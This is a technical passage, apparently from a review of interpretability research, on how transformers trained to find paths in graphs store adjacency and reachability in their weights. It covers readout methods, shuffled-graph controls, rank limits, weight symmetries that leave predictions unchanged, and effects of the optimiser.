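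Later work has found such a tendency in standard transformers. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, averaged a readout of the value matrix over five seeds, each with its own random graph. In 13 of 15 combinations of architecture and graph size, the gap between unobserved reachable pairs and unreachable pairs was larger than the gap between observed and unobserved reachable pairs. These models learn their embeddings and have a nonlinear feed-forward layer, so this doesn't contradict the D1–D3 result. It does mean that the absence of this tendency should be measured in ordinary models rather than assumed from the simplified one.

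A single graph is also weak evidence for a general claim. Reddy and colleagues varied the family of graph, and used ten seeds and five graph instances. They measured the rank correlation between how far apart nodes were in the graph and how far apart their vectors were in the model's final layer, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they don't agree at all. The average was 0.04 on chains and 0.63 on small-world graphs (mostly local links, with a few random long ones), although the models had memorised both almost perfectly. This correlation is a different quantity from the entries of W^M, but an experimenter who had tried only chains would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had tried only small-world graphs.

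### A design that withholds edges

The obvious next experiment is to remove some edges from training, but the follow-up studies don't do this. Both Zhong et al. and Feng et al. always include every one-edge path in the training set.

Withholding an edge means dropping every path that crosses it, which can change much else in the training data. Each withheld edge should therefore have a detour, so that its target stays reachable, and both of its end nodes should still appear in other moves. It would be best to train one model without a group of edges X and another without a separate group Y. The entry of W^M for each withheld edge can then be compared with the same entry in the model trained with that edge.

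Edge frequencies also need to match. On the chain, we could repeat the three D1 sequences three, four and three times, so that each edge appears as often as in D3. When the weights are zero, the gradient of W^M depends only on how often each move occurs, regardless of the target. The first training step would therefore produce identical W^M matrices for the two sets, and any later difference would have to come from how the longer paths affect W^V. For the groups X and Y, similar repetition can equalize the counts of the edges that appear in both models' training data.

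By Theorem 3, a withheld edge's entry falls, as a non-edge's does, but the gradient formula suggests that it may fall further. Suppose a graph has the edges 1→2, 2→4, 1→3, 3→4 and 5→3, and a model is trained on every edge except 1→3, plus the paths 1→2→4 and 5→3→4. Because the second path goes through node 3 to reach node 4, after one step from zero at a learning rate of 1, a model at node 1 with target node 4 gives node 3 about 2.7 times the probability of node 5, though neither 1→3 nor 1→5 occurs in training. The next step corrects the larger error at node 3 by lowering W^M(1,3) more than W^M(1,5). The withheld edge therefore ends up with a lower entry than the true non-edge because it would have been useful for reaching node 4. A fair test would compare withheld edges with non-edges whose end nodes appear about as often on paths to the same targets.

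### A score for each kind of entry

To measure any of this, the plots need a number. Zhong and colleagues took a step in this direction by reporting averages for a simplified model with 100 nodes, also trained to predict two steps ahead: 1.90 for true edges, against −0.01 for most other entries of W^M. But averages can hide individual failures. Here is an invented row of W^M for node 2 of a six-node graph, leaving out the entry for node 2 itself:

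| Next node | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | −1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Type | non-edge | edge, seen | edge, seen | edge, withheld | non-edge |

The three true edges average 0.5 and the two non-edges average −0.8, so the edge gap is 1.3. This looks good even though the model recovered only the seen edges. A ranking score makes the difference visible by measuring how often an edge has a higher entry than a non-edge in the same row, counting ties as half. Both seen edges have higher entries than both non-edges, so they score 4 out of 4, or 1.0. The withheld edge has a higher entry than node 1 but a lower one than node 6, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

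The score compares entries only within a row because rows with different amounts of training have different overall weight levels. The full score is the average over rows, reported separately for seen and withheld edges, with its spread across seeds and graphs. If the simplified transformer behaves as the gradients suggest, seen edges should score close to 1 and withheld edges around 0.5 or below. A score well above 0.5 for withheld edges would mean the model had inferred them.

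### Shuffled graphs as controls

A weight matrix can still score high without encoding individual edges. If most edges lead to a few popular nodes, a matrix that encodes only popularity will rank many edges above non-edges. A matrix that encodes only the node numbering will do the same in a graph whose edges all run from lower to higher numbers.

Interpretability researchers have met this problem when probing activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels that only the probe could learn, and judging the real result by how far it exceeds that control. The choice of what to shuffle also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's chain of reasoning, where a state's position already predicts part of the answer,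 so one of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position.

We can build a similar control for a weight readout, which has no fitted probe, by shuffling the graph. Each swap replaces two edges a→b and c→d with a→d and c→b, and we skip any swap that would duplicate an existing edge or break the numbering. After many swaps, every node has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges as before but mostly different neighbours. Scoring the trained matrix against, for example, 999 of these shuffled graphs shows how high a score can result from edge counts and numbering alone. If none of them scores as high as the real graph, the p-value is 1/1000, counting the real graph as one of the thousand.

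A stricter test is to train a second set of models on one of the shuffled graphs, using the same recipe. Each model's W^M should score high against the graph it was trained on and much lower against the other. If both sets scored higher against the original graph, the readout would be measuring something the two graphs share, or an artefact of the method.

An untrained model with random weights is a third control that requires little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. For the simplified transformer, this check adds little, since small random weights should score about 0.5. It is more useful when the readout passes through learned embeddings and a nonlinear layer, because an untrained model's score is then harder to predict.

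## Reading adjacency from a standard transformer

An ordinary one-layer transformer has no matrix that we could compare directly with the graph's adjacency matrix. Wang and colleagues used an embedding size of 120, so the value matrix is 120 × 120, and the feed-forward layer consists of a 120 × 480 matrix followed by a 480 × 120 matrix. For a 100-node graph, none of these has one row per node. A 120-node graph's adjacency matrix would have the same shape as the value matrix, but the value matrix's rows would still correspond to coordinates of the embedding space.

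To get a table of nodes, we have to attach the embeddings at one end and the output matrix at the other. Let W_t be the table of token embeddings, with one row of d numbers per node, and W_o the output matrix, with one column of d numbers per node. (The line break adds one more row and column, which we can ignore.) For any d × d matrix W that sits between them, the product

W_t W W_o

has one row and one column per node. Its entry in row i, column k is the amount that W adds to the logit of node k when it receives the embedding of node i. In the simplified transformer, W_t and W_o are identity matrices, so the product is W itself.

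### Earlier readouts in vocabulary space

Interpretability researchers projected the weights of language models in this way before *ALPINE*. Elhage and colleagues (2021) multiplied the token embeddings directly by the output matrix and read the result as a bigram table. According to *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), they also combined an attention head's value and output projections into one d × d matrix, W_OV = W_V W_O, which captures what the head writes. Multiplying the embeddings by W_OV and then by the output matrix shows how attending to one token changes the score of every other token.

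Geva and colleagues (2021) treated each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer as a key that responds to certain inputs, paired with a value vector that the unit adds to the output. They projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary to see which tokens each one promotes. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) cites this work as strong evidence that feed-forward weights store facts, and therefore keeps the two feed-forward matrices while replacing other weight matrices with key vectors. Dar and colleagues (2022) extended the projection to attention parameters.

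With path data, researchers can score the whole table against the graph, whereas with ordinary text they can mostly only check whether the top-ranked tokens look sensible.

### From the logits to two tables

The readouts in *ALPINE* come from rewriting the model's logits. Suppose the current node is i and the target is j, and write x_i for row i of W_t. If attention gives its whole share to the target, its output is x_j W^V. (The equations in *ALPINE* have no separate output projection, so W^V alone does the job of W_OV.) The model adds this to x_i, passes the sum through the feed-forward layer FFN, and adds the result to what went in:

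logits ≈ [FFN(x_j W^V + x_i) + x_j W^V + x_i] W_o.

The last two terms already separate the target from the current node. The feed-forward term mixes them, and Wang and colleagues split it by assuming that

FFN(x_j W^V + x_i) ≈ FFN(x_j W^V) + FFN(x_i).

Each of the four resulting terms now depends on one node only. Collecting those for the current node gives one table, and collecting those for the target gives the other:

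W^M′(i,·) = FFN(x_i) W_o + x_i W_o

W^V′(j,·) = x_j W^V W_o + FFN(x_j W^V) W_o

The logit of node k is then roughly W^M′(i,k) + W^V′(j,k), which has the same form as in the simplified transformer. If the theory also applies to the standard transformer, W^M′ should resemble the adjacency matrix and W^V′ should resemble the observed reachability matrix.

### What the split leaves out

For a linear layer without biases, the split would be exact. A standard feed-forward layer replaces negative numbers with zero, which introduces an error. Suppose a hidden unit receives 2 from the current node and −1 from the target. The unit outputs 1 when it receives both together, but 2 and 0, a total of 2, when it receives them separately. Biases aside, the split is wrong in exactly those units where the two inputs have opposite signs, and these are the only units that can respond to a particular combination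 of current node and target.

The hand-built transformer of Theorem 2 is an extreme case. The same researchers devised the model and the readout, yet the readout would miss the perfect copy of A that the model was designed to hold. The model's feed-forward layer subtracts c from every coordinate before it looks up the current node's edges. The current node's coordinate stays positive only because the target's row of R has added c to it. If we feed in the current node alone, as the formula for W^M′ requires, its coordinate is only 1, so every coordinate is negative after the subtraction and the layer outputs zeros. W^M′ is then the identity matrix, which contains no edges.

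Wang and colleagues tested the approximation in trained models by comparing its two sides for all combinations of target and current node. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.926 for a model trained on a 100-node graph and between 0.870 and 0.924 for larger graphs. They call this a good approximation, and it is good enough to rule out anything like the hand-built design. But at a similarity of 0.926, about 14% of the squared length of the true output is at right angles to the sum, and at 0.870 it is about 24%. These similarities may also slightly overstate how well the split works, because both sides contain the layer's output bias, a vector that is the same for every pair of nodes.

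The formulas also omit the trained models' positional embeddings and three layer normalisations. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size, so it gives v and 10v the same output. x_i's contribution therefore depends on the length of the vector the model adds to it, which varies with the target. The last normalisation, just before W_o, is fairly harmless for finding the highest-scoring next node at a given position, since it divides all of that position's logits by the same number. But it makes the absolute size of a readout entry hard to interpret, and comparing entries across rows of W^M′ is riskier than comparing them within a row.

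### The experiments and the attention check

Wang and colleagues generated random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes by numbering the nodes and drawing an edge from each node to each later one with probability 0.1. Because every edge leads to a later node, the graphs have no cycles. They put all source-target pairs joined by an edge into the training set and split the other pairs at random, half for training and half for testing. For each training pair they generated 20 random paths, and they added the one-edge path for every edge. The observed adjacency matrix therefore contains every edge, and the experiments test whether the model records the edges in its training data.

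They trained models with one to six layers and one to six heads, all with an embedding size of 120. The table gives the expected number of edges at each size, test accuracy, and the similarity figures for the one-layer, one-head models.

| Nodes | Expected edges | Test accuracy | Cosine similarity of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 495 | above 0.95 | 0.926 |
| 200 | 1,990 | above 0.95 | 0.924 |
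| 300 | 4,485 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.901 |
| 400 | 7,980 | mostly 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.870 |
| 500 | 12,475 | mostly 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.889 |

Adding heads made little difference. On the three larger graphs, models with three or more layers did slightly better than those with one or two, but six layers were hardly better than three.

Both readouts require attention to focus on the target, which these models had to learn. Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the test set for the five one-layer, one-head models and found almost all of the weight on the second token, the target. Attention was most concentrated in the 100-node and 200-node models, which were also the most accurate. In the models for larger graphs, more of the attention output comes from other tokens, so W^V′ describes those models less well.

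### The edges in W^M′

At 100 nodes, Wang and colleagues found that the large entries of W^M′ corresponded almost exactly to the real edges. Their plot shows the first 20 rows and columns, which cover 190 of the 4,950 possible edges. The match is looser for the larger graphs, though most real edges still have large entries.

A second measurement, the edge gap, covers the whole matrix. It is the average entry of W^M′ over true edges minus the average over non-edges. Here, both averages include only pairs in which the first node has the lower number. Without this restriction, a matrix that encoded only the node numbering would show a gap.

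In all five graphs, the gap grew during training and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues take this growth to mean that edges and non-edges become easier to separate. They may well be right, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because doubling every entry of a matrix doubles the gap without improving the separation. Cross-entropy training tends to inflate logits once a model has the right answers, so some growth would be expected anyway. The ranking score from the previous section, which compares an edge with the non-edges in its row, would not have this problem.

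The gap was also larger for smaller graphs. Wang and colleagues believe this is because 120 dimensions can approximate a small adjacency matrix better than a large one.

### The rank limit

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. W^M′ is the product of a matrix whose row for each node i is the 120 numbers FFN(x_i) + x_i, and W_o, which has 120 rows. Its rank is therefore at most 120, whatever the feed-forward layer does, because that layer's nonlinearity acts before the multiplication by W_o. The adjacency matrix of a 100-node graph is within this limit, but that of a 500-node graph with no cycles can have rank as high as 499.

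The four-node chain shows what happens when dimensions run short. Its adjacency matrix has three independent rows, one for each edge, so a model with two-dimensional embeddings can't reproduce it. But suppose that W_o places the four nodes at quarter turns around a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and that each current node produces the vector of its successor. Node 1 then produces (0, 1), node 2 produces (−1, 0) and node 3 produces (0, −1). The scores are:

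| Current ↓ next → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Row 3 is row 1 with the signs reversed, so the table has rank 2. It is a poor copy of the adjacency matrix, but the true edge has the highest score in every row. If we multiply the table by a large number, softmax gives the right move a probability close to 1.

With too few dimensions, the model therefore can't hold an exact copy of A, but this alone doesn't make it lose edges. It does make the scores of the non-edges unequal. Node 4 now scores lower than node 3 as a move from node 1, only because of its place on the circle. A graph whose nodes have many successors is harder to fit than a chain, and the first nodes of the 500-node graphs have about 50 successors each, so the limit plausibly also reduces accuracy somewhat there. We can't tell by how much from these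 experiments, because they kept the embedding size fixed and changed the graph. Training on one graph with several embedding sizes would be a cleaner test.

### Edges that bypass the feed-forward layer

*ALPINE* concludes in the caption to its W^M′ plots that "the adjacency matrix is stored in the FFN layer". The readout doesn't establish this, because one of the two terms in W^M′, x_i W_o, doesn't pass through the feed-forward layer.

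In principle that term could hold every edge. For example, using the four orthogonal embeddings Φ(1) to Φ(4) from the first section, the output matrix could have Φ(1) as its column for node 2, Φ(2) for node 3, Φ(3) for node 4, and zeros for node 1. The product W_t W_o would then be exactly the adjacency matrix of the chain, and the feed-forward layer could be empty. This is again the bigram table of Elhage and colleagues, with the graph stored in the dot products between the nodes' input and output vectors.

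Scoring FFN(x_i) W_o and x_i W_o separately against the graph would easily distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues report only the sum of the two terms, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

A similar point applies to W^V′ and the claim that attention stores reachability. The second term of W^V′ passes the target through the feed-forward layer, so the same feed-forward weights appear in both readouts. The simplified transformer avoided this overlap by design, because its feed-forward layer never received the output of attention.

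### Reachability in W^V′

For the reachability readout, Wang and colleagues grouped the entries of W^V′ by whether the node pair was observed to be reachable in the training paths, reachable but unobserved, or unreachable. They again left out pairs that the numbering rules out. They did this only for graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, because at larger sizes the approximation was too poor to tell the groups apart. The average entry was clearly higher for observed pairs, but almost the same for unobserved reachable pairs as for unreachable ones. Judging by these averages, the model had not combined path segments to infer reachability.

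Feng and colleagues' later averages, described in the previous section, show the opposite pattern. This may be partly because the unobserved group mixes different kinds of pairs. It includes transitive pairs, where no single training path runs from node k to target t, but also pairs where every path from k to t continues to another target, and pairs where k appears only as the source of paths to t. Nodes without incoming edges always fall into the last of these groups, where a low entry is harmless. The overall average can change with the mix of pairs, so separate averages for each kind would be more informative.

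### Accuracy by degree of test pair

If W^V′ really lacks transitive reachability, the model should fail on particular prompts, and we can say in advance which. Wang and colleagues gave each test pair with source s and target t a degree:

- **Degree 0:** R_obs(t,s) = 1, so some training path to t passes through s after its first node.
- **Degree 1:** the pair isn't of degree 0, but s has an edge to a node u with R_obs(t,u) = 1.
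- **Degree 2:** the pair is of neither lower degree, but s has an edge to a node u for which the pair (u,t) is of degree 1.
- **Degree 3 or more:** all remaining pairs.

In the chain with its three one-edge sequences and "1 3 1 2 3", the only observed entry for target 4 is node 4 itself. The pair from 2 to 4 has degree 2, because node 2 leads to node 3 and node 3 leads to node 4. The pair from 1 to 4 has degree 3. If we add the sequence "1 4 1 2 3 4", the pair from 2 to 4 drops to degree 0, because the training data now contains the whole route as the end of a longer path. Degree measures how far a pair is from the training data, which may differ from the number of steps in the route.

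For degrees 0 and 1, some neighbour of the source has a high entry in both tables. A degree-0 source has one because the training path had to continue to a neighbour. For degree 2 and above, no neighbour does, so the model has to guess at a node with several exits, as it did on the chain with the dead end.

Consistent with this division, measured accuracy was in most cases much lower for pairs of degree 2 or more than for pairs of degree 0 or 1, even in models with six layers and six heads. (The 100-node graph had no test pairs of degree 3 or more.) Overall accuracy does not reveal this gap. It is above 0.95 at 100 and 200 nodes, so failures on high-degree pairs can make up at most 5% of the test set.

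### How far the readout and the errors support each other

The same theory predicted both the averages of W^V′, which use only weights, and the accuracies, which use only the model's output. If W^V′ were an artefact of the projection, there would be no particular reason for accuracy to fall at degree 2 instead of at degree 1, or steadily with the length of the route.

W^M′ and W^V′ are also more closely tied to the model's behaviour than a probe would be, because they come from the model's own formula for the logits. If the approximations were exact, the two tables would determine every move. One could test the approximations by generating paths from W^M′ + W^V′ alone and counting how often they match the model's, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

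The agreement is a correlation, and other mechanisms would predict the same errors. For example, a model could store the endings of its training paths, together with the edges that lead into them. It could then complete a degree-0 pair from a stored ending and a degree-1 pair by taking one edge to reach a stored ending, but it would have trouble from degree 2 onwards. Such a model need not contain anything resembling a sum of two tables. Degree may also correlate with other sources of difficulty. A target that few training paths lead to tends to have few observed entries, and so more high-degree pairs, but it also gives the model fewer examples to learn from. Changing individual entries and checking whether the routes change with them would separate these explanations.

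### Blocksworld

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 73-node Blocksworld graph, where each node is an arrangement of four blocks. Nodes 0 to 23 are the 24 possible single towers, and node 0 has red on blue on orange on yellow. The other nodes are 36 arrangements with two stacks, 12 with three stacks, and one with all four blocks on the table. Each edge is a move of one block. There are 240 edges, about 5% of the 5,256 ordered pairs of different nodes. Every move can be undone, so edges run in both directions and you can no longer tell from the node numbers which way a path can run.

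They describe W^M′ as matching the adjacency matrix "almost perfectly", and the edge gap grew until convergence in every model. This is useful support because the graph comes from an existing planning benchmark and was not randomly generated. The same group's 2025 experiment on Blocksworld gave a less clear result, since some rare edges had weak weights.

The reachability result needs more care because any arrangement can lead to any other, so the true reachability matrix is all 1s and has no unreachable pairs for comparison. Some pairs are still unobserved because the training paths contain no cycles. The only move from a single tower is to put the top block on the table, and the only way into that tower is the reverse of this move. A path that passed through a tower would therefore have to return to the arrangement it came from. This means towers can only start or end a path, and the first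 24 columns of the observed reachability matrix are empty apart from the diagonal.

The first 24 columns of W^V′ are dark too, and the gap between observed and unobserved pairs grew during training in all models. Both results fit the theory, but a matrix that recorded only how often each node comes next, regardless of the target, would also have 24 dark columns. The diagonal entries in those columns would be better evidence, because a high value there would mean that the model favours a tower specifically when it is the target.

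Blocksworld has no test pairs of degree 2 or more, so Wang and colleagues could not check whether accuracy falls on such pairs as it does in the random graphs. The replication supports the edge readout much more than the claim about transitive reachability.

### Models with more layers and heads

The detailed readouts for the random graphs all come from models with one layer and one head. The method could handle extra heads if they all attended to the target, since their value matrices could then be treated as one. A head that attended elsewhere would add terms for other nodes on the path, which W^V′ cannot represent.

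A second layer makes adjacency harder to read from the weights. Its attention and feed-forward weights receive vectors in which the first layer has already mixed the current node with the target, so there is no fixed vector for node i to feed into them. The model could store some edges in each layer, or use the first layer to prepare a combination that only the second can use. *ALPINE* therefore offers only the accuracies by degree as evidence of what the larger models stored.

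## How far the training loss fixes the entries of a weight matrix

The training loss depends only on the model's predictions, and many different weight matrices give the same predictions. This complicates comparing a weight matrix with a graph, because the comparison assumes that the matrix's entries have a definite meaning. For the simplified transformer, we can work out exactly which features of W^M and W^V the predictions determine.

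### Shifts that leave every prediction unchanged

The logit of next node k is W^M(i,k) + W^V(j,k), where i is the current node and j the target. If we add a constant to every entry in row i of W^M, all logits at node i rise by that constant. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. The same is true for each row of W^V.

Columns can shift too. If we add a constant to column k of W^M and subtract the same constant from column k of W^V, the changes cancel in every logit. *ALPINE* mentions neither kind of shift, but both follow from its formula for the logits. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the row shift among many known parameter changes that leave a network's output the same.

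Suppose that nodes 1 and 2 can each be followed by node 3 or 4, and that the targets are nodes 5 and 6. To get the second pair of matrices below from the first, we subtract 3 from every entry in the node 3 column of W^M and add 3 to every entry in the node 3 column of W^V.

| | First pair: node 3 | First pair: node 4 | Second pair: node 3 | Second pair: node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W^M, current node 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
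| W^M, current node 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| W^V, target 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| W^V, target 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At node 1 with target 5, both pairs give logits of 3 and 0, so node 3 has a probability of 95%. The two pairs also agree on the other three combinations of node and target. But the first W^M looks like a record of the edges 1→3 and 2→4, while the second has the higher entry for node 4 in both rows.

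If the predictions must stay the same for every combination of current node and target, the weights can change only by these shifts. For any two next nodes k and k′, any change in W^M(i,k) − W^M(i,k′) must cancel the change in W^V(j,k) − W^V(j,k′). The first change can't depend on j and the second can't depend on i, so both are constant across all i and j. W^M can therefore change only by one constant per row plus one constant per column.

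The training loss allows more changes to the weights, because it covers only the combinations of current node and target that occur in training. In the chain's set of four sequences, node 3 occurs as a current node only with target 4, and no other current node occurs with that target. We could therefore change row 3 of W^M in any way, undo the change in row 4 of W^V, and leave the loss the same. When the model trains on only the three one-edge sequences, every trained row can be changed this way, which is why that model could do its training task without W^M. Longer paths remove this freedom because different current nodes then share targets.

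### The contrast that survives

Take two current nodes, i and i′, and two next nodes, k and k′, and compute

W(i,k) − W(i,k′) − W(i′,k) + W(i′,k′).

Any row or column constant enters this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In the example, the contrast is 4 for both versions of W^M.

We can also compute this contrast from the predictions alone. With target 5, the log-odds of node 3 over node 4 are 3 at node 1 and −1 at node 2, a difference of 4. With target 6, they are 1 and −3, again a difference of 4. This gives a direct test of the split into two tables for a standard transformer. If the contrast changes with the target, no pair of tables reproduces the model's predictions exactly.

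Subtracting the row average and the column average from each entry of a matrix, then adding back the overall average, keeps only this information. This turns both versions of W^M in the example into the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

This centring also removes some real information about the graph. Suppose every other node has an edge to a node with no outgoing edges. Outside that node's own row, its column in the adjacency matrix is all 1s, and centring makes it indistinguishable from a column of 0s. The model's predictions may still favour that node, but we can't determine from them which of the two matrices encodes this preference.

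### Heatmaps, thresholds and the edge gap

Row and column shifts appear on a heatmap as bright or dark stripes, such as the 24 dark columns that Wang and colleagues found in W^V′ for Blocksworld. To the extent that the readouts behave like W^M and W^V, we could brighten those columns and darken the same columns in W^M′ without changing any prediction.

Shifts also prevent a single cut-off from separating edges from non-edges. Comparing entries only within a row solves the problem for row shifts but not for column shifts, as the example shows. The ranking score is therefore worth computing both before and after centring.

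Adding a constant c to a column can also change the edge gap. The change is c times the difference between that column's share of all edges and its share of all non-edges. In the example, each column has half of the edges and half of the non-edges, so the gap is 2 for either W^M. In the four-node chain, the shares differ. If we count only pairs in which the first node has the lower number, as *ALPINE* does for its random graphs, there are three edges and three non-edges, and the column for node 2 has one edge and no non-edges. If W^M equals the adjacency matrix, the gap is 1. Subtracting 3 from that column reduces the gap to 0, and a matching change to W^V keeps the predictions the same.

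This is a minor concern for the random graphs in *ALPINE*, where every eligible pair has the same 10% chance of being an edge and most columns contain similar shares of the edges and the non-edges. In Blocksworld, the 24 single towers have one incoming edge each, so their columns contain 10% of the edges but 34% of the non-edges. Lowering every entry in those columns by 1 would raise the gap between the average edge and non-edge entries by 0.24. Training paths enter a tower only at their last step, so towers are rarely the next state, and this may account for some of the gap that Wang and colleagues measured.

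### How gradient descent picks one split

Training ends at one of the equivalent pairs, and under plain gradient descent the starting weights determine which one. The gradients in column k of W^M sum to the expected number of moves to node k, over all starting nodes and targets, minus the actual number. The gradients in column k of W^V have the same sum. In the gradient tables for the chain, for example, the column for node 2 sums to −0.75 in both matrices.

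With equal learning rates, the column sums of W^M and W^V therefore change by equal amounts at every step, so the difference between them keeps its initial value. A column shift would change this difference, so only one split between the two matrices is consistent with the initial weights. If both matrices start at zero, their column sums stay equal throughout training. Gradient descent also preserves the row totals, which determine the row constants.

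*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives a general version of this argument and compares it to Noether's theorem in physics. If adding the same number to every parameter in a group leaves the loss unchanged, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) keeps the sum of those parameters constant. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that a softmax layer has no other independent conserved quantities. The sums also stay constant with random batches and finite steps, because the gradient entries in each group sum to zero on every batch.

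Kunin and colleagues showed that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the sums that are otherwise conserved decay exponentially towards zero. They confirmed this on the last layer of an image classifier. By the same calculation, if W^M and W^V have the same decay rate, the difference between their column sums also decays, so the effect of the initial split fades and the column sums approach equality. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes weight decay as the only restoring force along directions that leave predictions unchanged.

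Adaptive optimisers such as Adam break the equality differently, by rescaling each entry's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In a simplified version, every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by η, and the gradient's sign determines the direction. On the chain's first step, one entry in the node 2 column of W^M rises and two fall, so the column sum drops by η. In W^V, two rise and one falls, so the sum grows by η. Plain gradient descent would have raised both sums by 0.75η. Marcotte and colleagues looked for conserved quantities under this simplified Adam in two-layer linear networks and attention layers, and found none except when every matrix is a single number.

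### Why entry size is not edge probability

Even if we knew the split, the size of an entry would depend on how often each edge appeared during training and on when training stopped.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single weight matrix that stores question-answer pairs with orthogonal embeddings. Under gradient descent, the loss on a pair that makes up a fraction p of the training data falls roughly as 1/(pt), where t is training time. The logit gap between right and wrong answers therefore grows roughly as log(pt). If two nodes have one exit each and one node appears ten times as often in training, its logit gap stays larger by about log 10, or 2.3, even though both exits have a probability of 100%.

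This imbalance depends on the optimiser. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) derives the same 1/(pt) rate for one-hot inputs, but finds that sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, learns common and rare items equally fast. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified form of Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices. An experimenter who infers item frequencies from the sizes of entries would reach different conclusions depending on which optimiser trained the model.

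The log-ratio limit that Thrampoulidis proved for observed next tokens is an exception, and *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds the same limit when a penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. If one next node is chosen three times as often as another, from the same current node and with the same target, its logit would be higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The limit still doesn't fix how much of this difference comes from W^M and how much from W^V.

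Noise in the training data can also determine the logit gap between right and wrong answers. If 10% of the answers in Li and colleagues' model are replaced by random draws from 100 possibilities, the gap that minimizes the loss is log 901, or 6.8, for both common and rare pairs. Adding a known amount of noise to a path experiment would give the entries a finite value to settle at, which clean paths don't.

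### Changes of basis in standard models

The training loss fixes the entries even less in standard transformers, because they multiply weight matrices together. If a vector passes through W_1 and then W_2 with nothing nonlinear in between, we can replace W_1 with W_1G and W_2 with G⁻¹W_2, for any invertible matrix G, without changing the product.

The value and output matrices of an attention head form such a pair, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the head's output determines only their product. If the value matrix is square and invertible, choosing its inverse as G turns it into the identity matrix and moves everything it contained into the output matrix, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two stores reachability. The query and key matrices, which set the attention shares, can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output.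 According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), earlier work fully characterised such changes for standard transformer designs and confirmed that they preserve outputs to machine precision.

The training loss constrains a feed-forward layer more tightly because a nonlinearity sits between its two matrices. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, apart from degenerate cases, the hidden units of two-layer networks of this type can only be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's function. The loss therefore determines the hidden units more fully than the coordinates inside an attention head.

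Node-by-node readouts avoid most of this ambiguity. Ignoring layer normalisation, suppose we use an invertible matrix G to change the basis of every vector that the model passes between its components. The embeddings W_t become W_tG, the output matrix W_o becomes G⁻¹W_o, and the matrices between them change to match. The Gs cancel in W^M′ and W^V′, so these readouts stay the same even though every raw matrix changes.

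Row and column shifts don't cancel in this way. For instance, the feed-forward layer's output bias adds the same vector of scores to every row of W^M′ and again to every row of W^V′, although the model adds it only once. The resulting column pattern contains no information about any particular current node, and subtracting each column's average removes it.

### Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique

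In all of these ambiguities, different weights give the same predictions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single, fully known set of weights has a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly by itself. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network's activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

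The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell as the network learned more functions at once, up to four.

*ALPINE* resembles the second approach, since Wang and colleagues also began with an algorithm and then looked for its two tables. Finding the tables doesn't rule out that another algorithm would match equally well. However, Wang and colleagues derived one formula for each table from the model's structure, whereas Méloux and colleagues searched over many subsets of neurons and many ways to interpret them. An accidental match with thousands of node pairs is much less likely without such a search. Méloux and colleagues didn't test transformers or path-finding, so we can't infer from their counts how many explanations a path-finding model has.

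*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies this question in pre-trained language models from three families and finds that alternative neuron groups are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If path models behave similarly, their explanations would be least certain for test pairs of degree 2 or more, where the model often has to guess.

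Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept several explanations if they all predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. Any of the equivalent pairs of W^M and W^V is enough to predict the next node, but finding out which matrix stores a preference for a popular node also requires knowing the starting weights and the optimiser.

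## How the stored graph changes with the training objective

Nearly all the weights discussed so far come from models trained only to predict the next node. A different objective produces different gradients, and if the theory behind the readouts is right, we should be able to work out from them which entries of W^M and W^V will change. Two follow-ups to *ALPINE* do this on the same path-finding task. Zhong and colleagues added a second prediction, for the node two steps ahead. Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, letting the model generate its own paths and rewarding the good ones.

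### Predicting two steps ahead

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several future tokens at each position, but it still generates one token at a time after training. With two tokens, the loss is the usual next-node loss plus a second loss for the node after that.

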